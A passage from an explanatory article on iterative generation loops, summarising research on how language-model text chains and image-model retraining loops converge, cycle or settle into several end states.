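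Every combination of model, task and trait had a slope that implied convergence. Convergence was strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased it. One starting text was a furious message to a former friend. After 50 continuations by GPT-3.5, the text had become a tribute to someone who had died, but after 50 rephrasings it was still a message ending the friendship.

These fits contain information that a loop diagram lacks. On average, texts became shorter under GPT-3.5 and longer under GPT-4o-mini, although the two chains would have identical diagrams. Estimates from the first ten steps also matched the results after 50 steps reasonably well, though Perez and colleagues judged this only by eye.

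A straight line can still falsely imply a single resting point. Under the two Llama 3 models, positivity split into two clusters, so a resting point between them would describe few texts. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tracked the exact sentences. When a model always chose the most likely token, it soon repeated itself or fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5, for instance, kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, new sentences kept appearing, so an average such as positivity may settle while the text keeps changing.

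### Image loops with one end state or several

In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (February 2026) give conditions for an image loop to settle into a simple pattern. The loop must have a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting images, and each pass must shrink most kinds of variation. They compare the result to Alvin Lucier's 1969 sound work *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which he played a recording of his voice into a room and re-recorded it until only the room's resonant tones remained. In matrix terms, repetition favours the combinations with the largest eigenvalues.

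Vats and colleagues tracked how far each generation's images were from the previous generation's and from the originals. If both distances stop changing, the loop has probably settled. One model, retrained without labels on its own handwritten digits, was still drifting after 100 generations, and its digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. In another model, retrained with labels, photographs of animals turned into textures and blobs within five generations. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the data can be compressed. Compressibility gives a rough idea of how a loop will fail, but not of which images will survive.

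The comparison case was a fixed program that turns images of horses into images of zebras and back. After 200 passes, the result depended on the starting image. Loops in which users' tastes follow the model can also have many end states, so no single prior would predict where such a loop ends up.

Iterated learning and fitted resting points therefore predict end states better than loop diagrams do, but only if the developer has measured the bias, sampling method and selection, and these stay fixed. To estimate where a larger loop is heading, the developer can start two small runs with the same recipe from very different data. If the runs converge, as the Llama 2 runs nearly did, the larger loop will probably end up in roughly the same place. If they stay apart, the outcome depends partly on the starting data.
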